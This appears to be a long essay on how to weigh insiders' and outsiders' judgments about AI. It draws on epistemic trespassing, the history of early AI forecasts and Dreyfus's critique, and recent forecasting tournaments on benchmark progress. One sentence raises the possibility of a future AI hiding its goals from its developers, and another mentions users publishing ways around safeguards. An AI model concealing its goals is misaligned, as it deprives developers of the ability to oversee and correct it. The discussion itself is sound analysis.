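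When a claim is about understanding, philosophers, linguists and psychologists are the ones who contribute to the field, and engineers need interactional expertise, the ability to talk with those specialists about their subject. If the claim concerns processes inside a particular model, someone also has to know how to examine that model's internals. Interactional expertise in machine learning helps with a dated forecast, but neither talking about a field nor contributing to it gives anyone much practice in assigning probabilities.

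### Trespassing in both directions

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) discusses experts who pass judgment in fields outside their expertise. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. As an example of trespassing in AI, the Prindle Institute cites James Cameron, the director of the original *Terminator* films, who was asked whether AI was an existential risk and replied that he had warned everybody in 1984.

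Ballantyne is mainly interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is whether a larger language model will learn to reason. Engineers know how models have improved with scaling, which means using more data, computing power and parameters. Linguists and psychologists know what counts as evidence of grammar or reasoning, and how a shortcut can imitate it. A linguist who announces that scaling will fail is therefore likely to be trespassing, or making judgments outside their expertise, and so is an engineer who announces that a model can reason because its scores went up.

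Ballantyne thinks that trespassers who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. According to a well-known story, Frederick Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Some critics are just as dismissive of scaling results, because they think a model trained only on text cannot grasp meaning however large it gets. Ballantyne accepts this defence from people who dismiss astrology, but he warns that calling a field worthless is much easier than knowing it is. Jelinek's experience was decent evidence about how to build speech recognisers, but it was no evidence about whether they understand anything.

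Trespassers can also argue that their own field's evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne expects this to be rare, because people would usually stop arguing if anyone had such evidence. AI is an important exception. If a linguist claims that no model can do a task, engineers can refute the claim without knowing any linguistics by showing that their model does it in a fair test. They would need some linguistics to claim that the model understands language. Linguists have no equally direct way to reach a conclusion about scaling.

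Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over to the new field. Sometimes they do. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the two tasks were almost the same. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People can also apply skills where they don't belong. When a group of middle school students were asked how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he "only had to add". An engineer who treats reasoning as one more score to raise may be making a similar mistake, and so may a linguist who assumes that whatever is hard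 to explain in grammar must be hard for a model to learn.

Ballantyne recommends asking experts who move into a new field for their track record in it, as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play bebop to sit down and play. Their own confidence is a poor substitute, because people who know little about a subject tend not to notice how little they know.

Experts can stay within their competence by making conditional claims. A linguist can say that if a model never learns to track who did what to whom, it will misread certain sentences, and leave others to find out whether it learns this. Experts can also work with people from the other field, which Ballantyne compares to having a right of way across someone's land. Chen, Belkin and their colleagues, a group of two philosophers, a linguist and a machine-learning theorist, did this when they wrote about human-level intelligence.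 Ballantyne admits that collaboration is not a complete answer, since a collaborator may hold unusual views and the outsider may be unable to tell. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that experts working outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but add that these experts must also know how and to whom to defer.

### When AI is a cognitive island

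Knowing whom to defer to can itself take expertise. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it produces results that an average adult can judge, as car repair does. In a subtle field, only experts can tell good work from bad. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust it. A field is a cognitive island if it is subtle and has no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

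Non-specialists can judge much of AI for themselves. Someone who has never written a line of code can see whether an app does what they asked for. Nguyen, however, lists number theory among the fields where plausibly only experts can recognize expertise, because he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Proof-checking software such as Lean has partly changed this. A novice can now learn that a program has verified every step of a proof, though someone competent still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

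Claims about whether models understand are much closer to an island. Bender and Bubeck do not accept a common test, and no working machine depends on the answer the way reactors depend on particle physics. Forecasts for the 2030s are a mixed case, because everyone may eventually see the result but nobody can check it yet. Nguyen calls a near-island a cognitive swamp, and his example is high-end finance, which outsiders could hardly check before the mortgage crash. Whether a future AI system would hide its goals from its developers belongs in the same category, and clear evidence may arrive only after the developers have had to decide whether to release it.

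On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, people have to choose their advisers with the same judgment they hope to improve. Suppose an alignment researcher expects very fast progress. The most optimistic engineers will seem the most perceptive, so the researcher will trust them on the next question and grow more confident. A colleague who expects progress to stall will do the same with the critics. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. The two colleagues can't solve this by appointing a panel of experts, because they would choose different people. The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet have an easier job because they only have to rule on tasks, most of which have results that people can inspect.

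Nguyen reports computer simulations by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner in which listening to everyone equally worked only on the assumption that confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, it spread whatever beliefs were already entrenched.

### Who is most certain

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), which grew out of research on the guidance of nuclear missiles, argues that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it but rely on others' results, such as programme managers. This dip gives the trough its name. The people who produce the knowledge about the technology are closer to it but moderately uncertain, because they know how many judgment calls went into each figure. Uncertainty is highest among people who are alienated from the technology or committed to a rival.

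If AI follows the same pattern, a researcher who ran a safety test should sound less sure of the result than the executive who quotes it or the investor who read about it. MacKenzie would expect the most doubt from someone committed to a rival approach, as LeCun is. The researcher and the executive are both insiders, so it helps to ask what a confident insider has personally measured.

The evidence only partly supports the trough. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. She found it hard to separate those who produced knowledge about the models from those who used it, because several groups at different sites contributed to each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing their models' shortcomings, so producers are not always the best judges.

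Both complications apply to AI. Engineers use their own models to write code and often test them on benchmarks that academics built. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may notice an invented case long before the people who trained the chatbot do. MacKenzie's curve is also schematic and has no scale, so it can't be used to calculate how much to discount anyone's confidence. It describes how certain people are, and a moderately uncertain engineer can still be wrong.

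### Where experts learn from their mistakes

Psychologists have found that the kind of task an expert does is a better guide to the quality of their judgment than their confidence is. In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions and found good judgment among livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters, and poor judgment among clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. The successful groups tended to face similar problems repeatedly, to judge things rather than human behaviour, and to find out whether they had been right.

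Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters. In 2009 they jointly argued that expert intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had long practice in it with fast, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal wards could sometimes tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers have as many years of practice, but prices are too irregular for them to learn much.

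Mizrahi takes a harsher view of experts in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' judgments or even chance, and that they have much the same biases as novices. Shanteau's comparison suggests this is too sweeping, since it fits stockbrokers much better than livestock judges.

Insiders' predictions about the next training run come closer than their other judgments to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Before a large run, a lab can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors and extend it to the planned size. The team learns within weeks or months how far off it was, then does the same for the next model. But the curve usually describes a model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, and particular abilities follow it less regularly, so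 an engineer could forecast that error very well and still be surprised by what the finished model can do.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive meet neither condition. Human-level AI has never existed before, people disagree about what would count, and a forecaster who names a year gets one result, possibly decades later. Forecasts of benchmark scores six months ahead fall in between. Forecasters get results often enough to learn something, although a new training method can make the lessons obsolete.

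Engineers also get feedback on only some of their safety judgments. They find out quickly when users publish a way around a safeguard, but not when a failure goes unnoticed. Outsiders' judgments vary just as much in how easily they can be tested. A psychologist who suspects that a model passed a test by using a shortcut can remove the shortcut and see the result the same afternoon. But no experiment can test a philosopher's view that machines could never understand anything, whatever they do.

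Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and may not notice when they move from one to the other. The head of a training team who correctly predicted the results of the last six runs may feel equally sure about AI in 2035. A non-specialist can ask how many of that person's ten-year forecasts are old enough to check.

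## The historical record from Dartmouth to the 2010s

The founders of AI made forecasts whose deadlines passed decades ago, so we can now check them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked those forecasts before their deadlines, and most of his own claims are also old enough to check.

### What the founders predicted

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. The first three were mathematicians, and Rochester had helped design an early IBM computer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four hoped to make machines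 use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected the right group to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

This forecast is vaguer than its reputation suggests, since almost any progress on any one problem could count as a significant advance. The four were more specific about hardware. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and small for many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write good enough programs. Rochester's machine, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out that expecting intelligence from such a computer meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted, which they say was not obviously wrong at the time.

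Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, made four predictions that were easier to check, each with a deadline of ten years. Simon presented them at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and he and Newell published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The table adds three later forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry.

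| Forecast | Source | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Missed by decades |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Depends on the critics |
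| "Most theories in psychology" will be computer programs or statements about them | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| Machines will be proving "interesting theorems in number theory" | Gelernter, 1960 | 1963 | Missed |
| Machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | Simon, 1960 | 1980 | Missed |
| The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" | Missed, if a generation is 30 years |

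The chess forecast came true when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, on vastly more powerful hardware than Simon had, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. The music forecast is the hardest to assess. Simon told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting, so the forecast may have required only that a few more such judges agree.

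Simon gave no probabilities. If he had been only 60% sure of each forecast, four misses would have given him a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. But all four forecasts relied on the assumption that the methods of 1957 would keep improving quickly, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to four.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the original forecasts and found that people often exaggerate them. He doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. But this caveat doesn't settle what Simon meant, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them.

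The Minsky forecast in the table comes from *Computation* (1967), where he wrote that he was "convinced" of it. He had been more cautious in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime (he died in 2016). By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage (2001). The same article says Simon promised machines that could do any human work by 1985, five years later than the deadline he set in 1960, so these forecasts are best read in the original.

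The most extreme forecast of the period, attributed to Minsky, may have been invented. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach wrote that many of Minsky's colleagues said they would need 15 years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, complained that Darrach had described things he never saw and made up many other quotations. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky later recalled expecting AI to take between four and 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky or to show what insiders believed in 1970.

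The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts openly. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be improving their own design by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

The founders may have been more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Simon's first deadlines had passed by then, so the survey can't show what the same people would have said in 1957.

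### Dreyfus's case against the field

Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there (Brey, 2001). In his combative report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. He quoted Simon's four forecasts and checked progress toward them with two years left.

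Early AI programs were doing badly. Newell, Simon and a colleague announced a chess program in 1958, but in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading cyberneticist had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem, which says that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, was one of the first in Euclid, and that Pappus had given the same proof around AD 300. Bubeck's list of "open" problems involved a similar mistake 60 years later, since many of them already had answers in the literature.

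Dreyfus saw the same thing happen in game playing, problem solving, translation and the recognition of patterns such as printed letters. Researchers succeeded early on simple cases, predicted that the rest would follow, and then stalled. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. In 1966, a year after Dreyfus's report, an advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding. So Dreyfus was right about translation and right to doubt Simon's deadlines.

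Much of his evidence came from insiders. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation grim. Newell admitted in 1962 that most problems in organizing his programs were still unsolved. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, another translation researcher, gave the best example. A child looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could infer this, since people know too many facts for anyone to list. Oettinger's and Newell's admissions deserved extra weight, as Weil's did, and anyone in 1965 could have looked them up.

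Dreyfus added a theory of what the programs lacked. He thought that people use three abilities that digital computers do not have:

- Fringe consciousness is awareness of things one isn't attending to. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn.
- People can tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. In Newell and Simon's work on planning, the programmers had made this distinction themselves before the program ran.
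- People tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a scientist at a nuclear test site.

He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas. Programs could handle rote association, such as word-by-word translation, and simple formal tasks, such as checkers or reading a typed page. They could make a little progress on complex formal tasks such as chess. Everyday activities, including the use of language, were out of reach.

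Dreyfus argued that this limit was permanent because a computer needs its information in separate, unambiguous pieces. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. A machine that has to fix each meaning before using it therefore goes round in a circle. Facts create a similar problem. A horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, might decide a race. If the machine considers every such fact, it never finishes, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss what a person would notice.

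In the middle of his report Dreyfus wrote that the boundary of what digital computers could do "may be near", but by the conclusion he had dropped the "may". He asked what researchers could do towards building intelligent machines, and answered, "Nothing directly." In the short run he recommended combining people with computers, and in the long run developing "non-digital automata". This part of the report was wrong. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues note, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages well enough to understand. They can now do much more, and current language models correctly interpret the word "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example.

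### Whether he was right for the right reasons

Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, particularly about ambiguity. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, agreed after reading the report. Chess supports them only in part. Dreyfus correctly explained that the programs of his day played badly because they could neither examine enough moves nor pick out the promising ones. But he also wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Deep Blue won largely by examining moves at enormous speed, so a machine could beat a person at chess without playing the way people do.

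Dreyfus's explanation holds up better for language. Researchers never managed to write enough rules and definitions to cover ordinary speech, and the systems that eventually succeeded learned from examples. A language model starts with arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts billions of them to improve its predictions of text. No one programs in a definition of "pen". To process a sentence, the model builds a provisional representation of each word from other words in the passage, then refines it over many layers of calculation. No word's meaning has to be settled before the others, so the circle Dreyfus described does not arise, even though the model runs on a digital computer.

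Dreyfus came close to seeing this. He wrote that people learn everyday skills from examples and formal ones from rules, and that a computer could understand and translate a language only if someone programmed it to learn about the world. But he thought that learning a language already required the three human abilities, so learning offered no way around them. Learning systems count most directly against this step of his argument. A defender could reply that the models do not have fringe consciousness and only imitate its results, but Dreyfus also made claims in the report about what digital computers would be able to do, and those were wrong.

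Dreyfus's error may have been loose wording. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the hand-written symbols and rules of the time, and notes that Shannon used the term in a similar way. Armstrong and colleagues take Dreyfus literally and ignore his later statement that he had never called AI impossible. The text partly supports both readings. Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, though he thought it would take far too long. But he also wrote that machines with the necessary flexibility "could not be digital computers", which is hard to read as a remark about programming style.

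In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, identified Dreyfus's underlying mistake. He wrote that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that none could. Dreyfus had good evidence that one family of programs was failing, but much less about programs that nobody had written yet.

Some insiders were already working on a different approach, which simulated networks of nerve cells. The Dartmouth proposal listed these "neuron nets" among its seven topics, and Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them. In 1963 Shannon called this line of research important in the long run, but expected no spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. In a later essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described two rival schools. One manipulated symbols using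 logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated neurons, used statistics and concentrated on learning. Most of the 1965 critique applies to the symbol school, but today's systems descend from the neural one.

### Who should have looked more reliable

Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge these cases as a careful reader would have at the time, without knowing how they turned out. The Dartmouth proposal did well by this standard. Its four authors were the nearest thing to experts the field had, some of them had built working machines, and they broke the problem into parts and knew about many of the difficulties. Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in AI who contradicted the people who had one. His report had a few signs of quality, such as detailed knowledge of recent work and testable claims, but Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1965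 would have been justified in finding it implausible. They conclude that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than his, but the reverse proved true.

That may be too kind to Dartmouth. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of the analysis, noted that the proposal resembled an industrial project estimate, with a fixed staff and schedule. The natural comparison is with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's failed attempt in the 1980s to build a new generation of intelligent computers. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted that ten people would not finish such a programme in two months.

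It may also be too hard on Dreyfus's readers, because he made different kinds of claims. He gave references for his account of what the programs had failed to do, so a reader could have checked it without trusting him. But a reader had good reason to doubt his claim about what digital computers could never do. The insiders were badly wrong about dates, but right that digital machines could eventually play championship chess and prove important theorems. The reversal that Armstrong and colleagues describe therefore holds for forecasts for the 1960s and 1970s, but not for the longer run.

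Their modest advice is that the computer scientists of 1965 should have accepted that Dreyfus might be partly right and watched to see whether the cycle of excitement and stalling continued. The scientists could have done this without deciding whether philosophers are good judges of AI.

### Predictions from the Chinese room

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to find testable predictions in a 1980 argument by the philosopher John Searle, which seems to make none. Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. To people outside, his replies look like those of a Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either. He allowed that a machine might behave exactly like a person, so his conclusion sets no limit on what AI can do.

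The intuitions behind it are more useful, and Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from them:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and grasping their meaning may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding will not succeed. A program called SHRDLU could obey an order to pick up a big red block, but the words had no meaning for it outside its small simulated world.
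3. If two otherwise equal teams try to build a machine that can pass for human in conversation, the team using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than the one programming ordinary computers.

They judged the first two correct, because the field had moved away from hand-written symbols, and said it was too early to judge the third. That shift is decent evidence for the prediction about symbol-handling programs but weak evidence for the one about philosophy, since it doesn't show that philosophers' progress helped anyone build the next systems. The prediction about brain-like components now looks wrong. Today's models borrow the idea of a network from the brain, but they run on ordinary digital hardware, and no machine made of brain-like parts comes close to them.

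The method has a weakness that the authors partly acknowledge. Searle might reject all three predictions, and a reader who knows what happened can easily find an intuition in his text that fits. The authors extracted the prediction about symbols long after the symbolic approach had declined, so Searle deserves less credit for it than if he had written it down in 1980. The method is safer with current arguments, because a critic who says today that language models lack understanding can also say what the next model will therefore fail to do.

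### Ninety-five timelines

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, collected 257 published predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues found little agreement among these timelines. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of all the timelines placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts and non-experts both favoured that range, as did forecasters whose predicted dates had already passed.

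A wait of about 20 years is short enough to be interesting and long enough that the forecaster won't soon be embarrassed. If people keep predicting it whatever the year, their forecasts contain little information about AI. But the similar spreads of expert and non-expert forecasts don't prove that the two groups were equally accurate. One group's forecasts could still be centred much nearer the true date, which nobody knew in 2014. A forecaster who always says "20 years" will eventually be right. Forecasts of 20 years made from 2005 to 2012 point to 2025 to 2032, and some scholars, such as Chen and his co-authors, think human-level AI is already here.

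Muehlhauser found another reason for caution when he sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection. About 70% came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists read and corresponded with each other, so their forecasts were hardly independent. The people who searched for forecasts also had social ties to the futurists, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from other circles, such as machine learning, would have found a different set.

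### The people nobody quotes

Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement between 1956 and 1973. After that, he found, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might soon see, and the collection includes only three individual forecasts of it made between 1971 and 1992. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. At a 1984 panel, while that boom was still growing, senior AI researchers warned that their colleagues' inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter".

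Some insiders had doubts from the start. Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth organizers, said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, and in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs but did not consider himself an expert on computers, heard McCarthy and Minsky make the optimistic case at the 1961 discussion. He asked "how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person.

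Muehlhauser guesses he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. He thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of serious study. He admits he can't be sure, because he knows what happened over the next 50 years.

People often quote Simon's and Minsky's forecasts because they failed memorably, but seldom quote Shannon's, which were dull and mostly sensible. This makes the insiders of the period look worse than they were. Critics look better than they were because the weak ones are forgotten. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book attacking AI in 1961, four years before Dreyfus. He argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.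 Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters, partly because Taube never explained why the theorem would not also rule out intelligent brains. Yet anyone who believed Taube would have been as right as Dreyfus's readers to doubt that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, since pessimism alone was enough to get that forecast right.

We can't infer much from Dreyfus's success about how often outside critics are right, because that would require counting the forgotten critics too, and there is no list of them. Dreyfus was also judging programs whose rules people wrote by hand, so his record shouldn't count in favor of critics of today's learning systems, just as Simon's shouldn't count against the developers of those systems. A fairer comparison would be to give many forecasters the same questions in advance and keep all their answers, including the unremarkable ones.

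## Forecasts with known outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a comparison of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments, and 89 were experts. The tournament rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

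### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

Four of those answers concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
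| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% has 0.95, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. All four forecasts depended on how fast language models would improve, so, like Simon's four predictions, they aren't separate tests.

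Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

AI experts forecast progress in their field more accurately than superforecasters did, but climate experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the climate experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.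 In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. A general tendency to expect a lot from one's own technology would produce this pattern even if the AI experts had no special insight into AI.

Forecasters who expect progress, for good reasons or bad, tend to beat those who expect little on benchmark questions. These questions are usually about the best score that any system has achieved, which can rise but never fall, and researchers tend to build new benchmarks out of tasks that current systems fail. A fair test of the critics would also include questions about weaknesses they expect to last, such as AI systems making up facts.

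The superforecasters are an imperfect stand-in for outsiders. They don't build AI, but they aren't philosophers or linguists either. Their caution about MATH probably came from a general expectation that most things change slowly, which works well on most questions, rather than from a theory of what language models lack. So their poor results on AI are weak evidence about whether Bender's arguments are sound. The tournament's AI experts also may not have been insiders, since a person can be an expert on AI without building frontier systems.

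Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. Many questions favored these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, when an insider and an outsider disagree about next year, it makes sense to extend the trend first and then ask each of them why it should change.

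Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-run risks to humanity, so an alignment researcher can't use short-run scores to decide whose risk estimate to believe. More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Institute has also set up LEAP, a standing panel that surveys experts about AI repeatedly.

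### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH, had started a smaller contest in August 2021. He asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the first results. The best system in 2021 had scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were too confident as well as too low.

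The timing made the MATH forecast look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. But a forecaster who was off by only a day would have expected a score much higher than 12.7%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

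Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a test of recognizing actions in videos. The fourth benchmark, which measures whether a system can still recognize images that someone has altered to fool it, was the only one on which progress was slower than expected. This fits critics' long-standing claim that AI systems are brittle, although one result is weak support for it. A forecasting contest based only on exam scores would not have produced this evidence.

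Steinhardt had found the forecasters surprisingly optimistic, because they expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what any model could do. But nobody had recorded the researchers' forecasts, so he couldn't check his suspicion.

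A year later, Steinhardt had changed his mind about the experts. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The order of the experts and superforecasters is provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024. Those results were not yet known, so Steinhardt judged the forecasts against what Metaculus expected by then.

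He thinks the experts seemed to improve because he had previously been judging them by remarks they made in hallways, whereas in the tournament they gave written probabilities and could earn a small reward for accuracy. If he is right, an insider's considered forecast deserves much more weight than the same insider's offhand comment. Most of what the public hears from insiders is closer to offhand comment.

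Some of the experts' lead may also have come from knowing about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. A model had just reached 50.3%, and Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters hadn't taken that into account, which is the sort of error an outsider can fix in an afternoon.

Contest results understate how much insiders know when people who already know an answer sit out in fairness to others. A commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* had taken part in both contests but skipped the MMLU question, having learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

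### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the next year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
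| Cybench: professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
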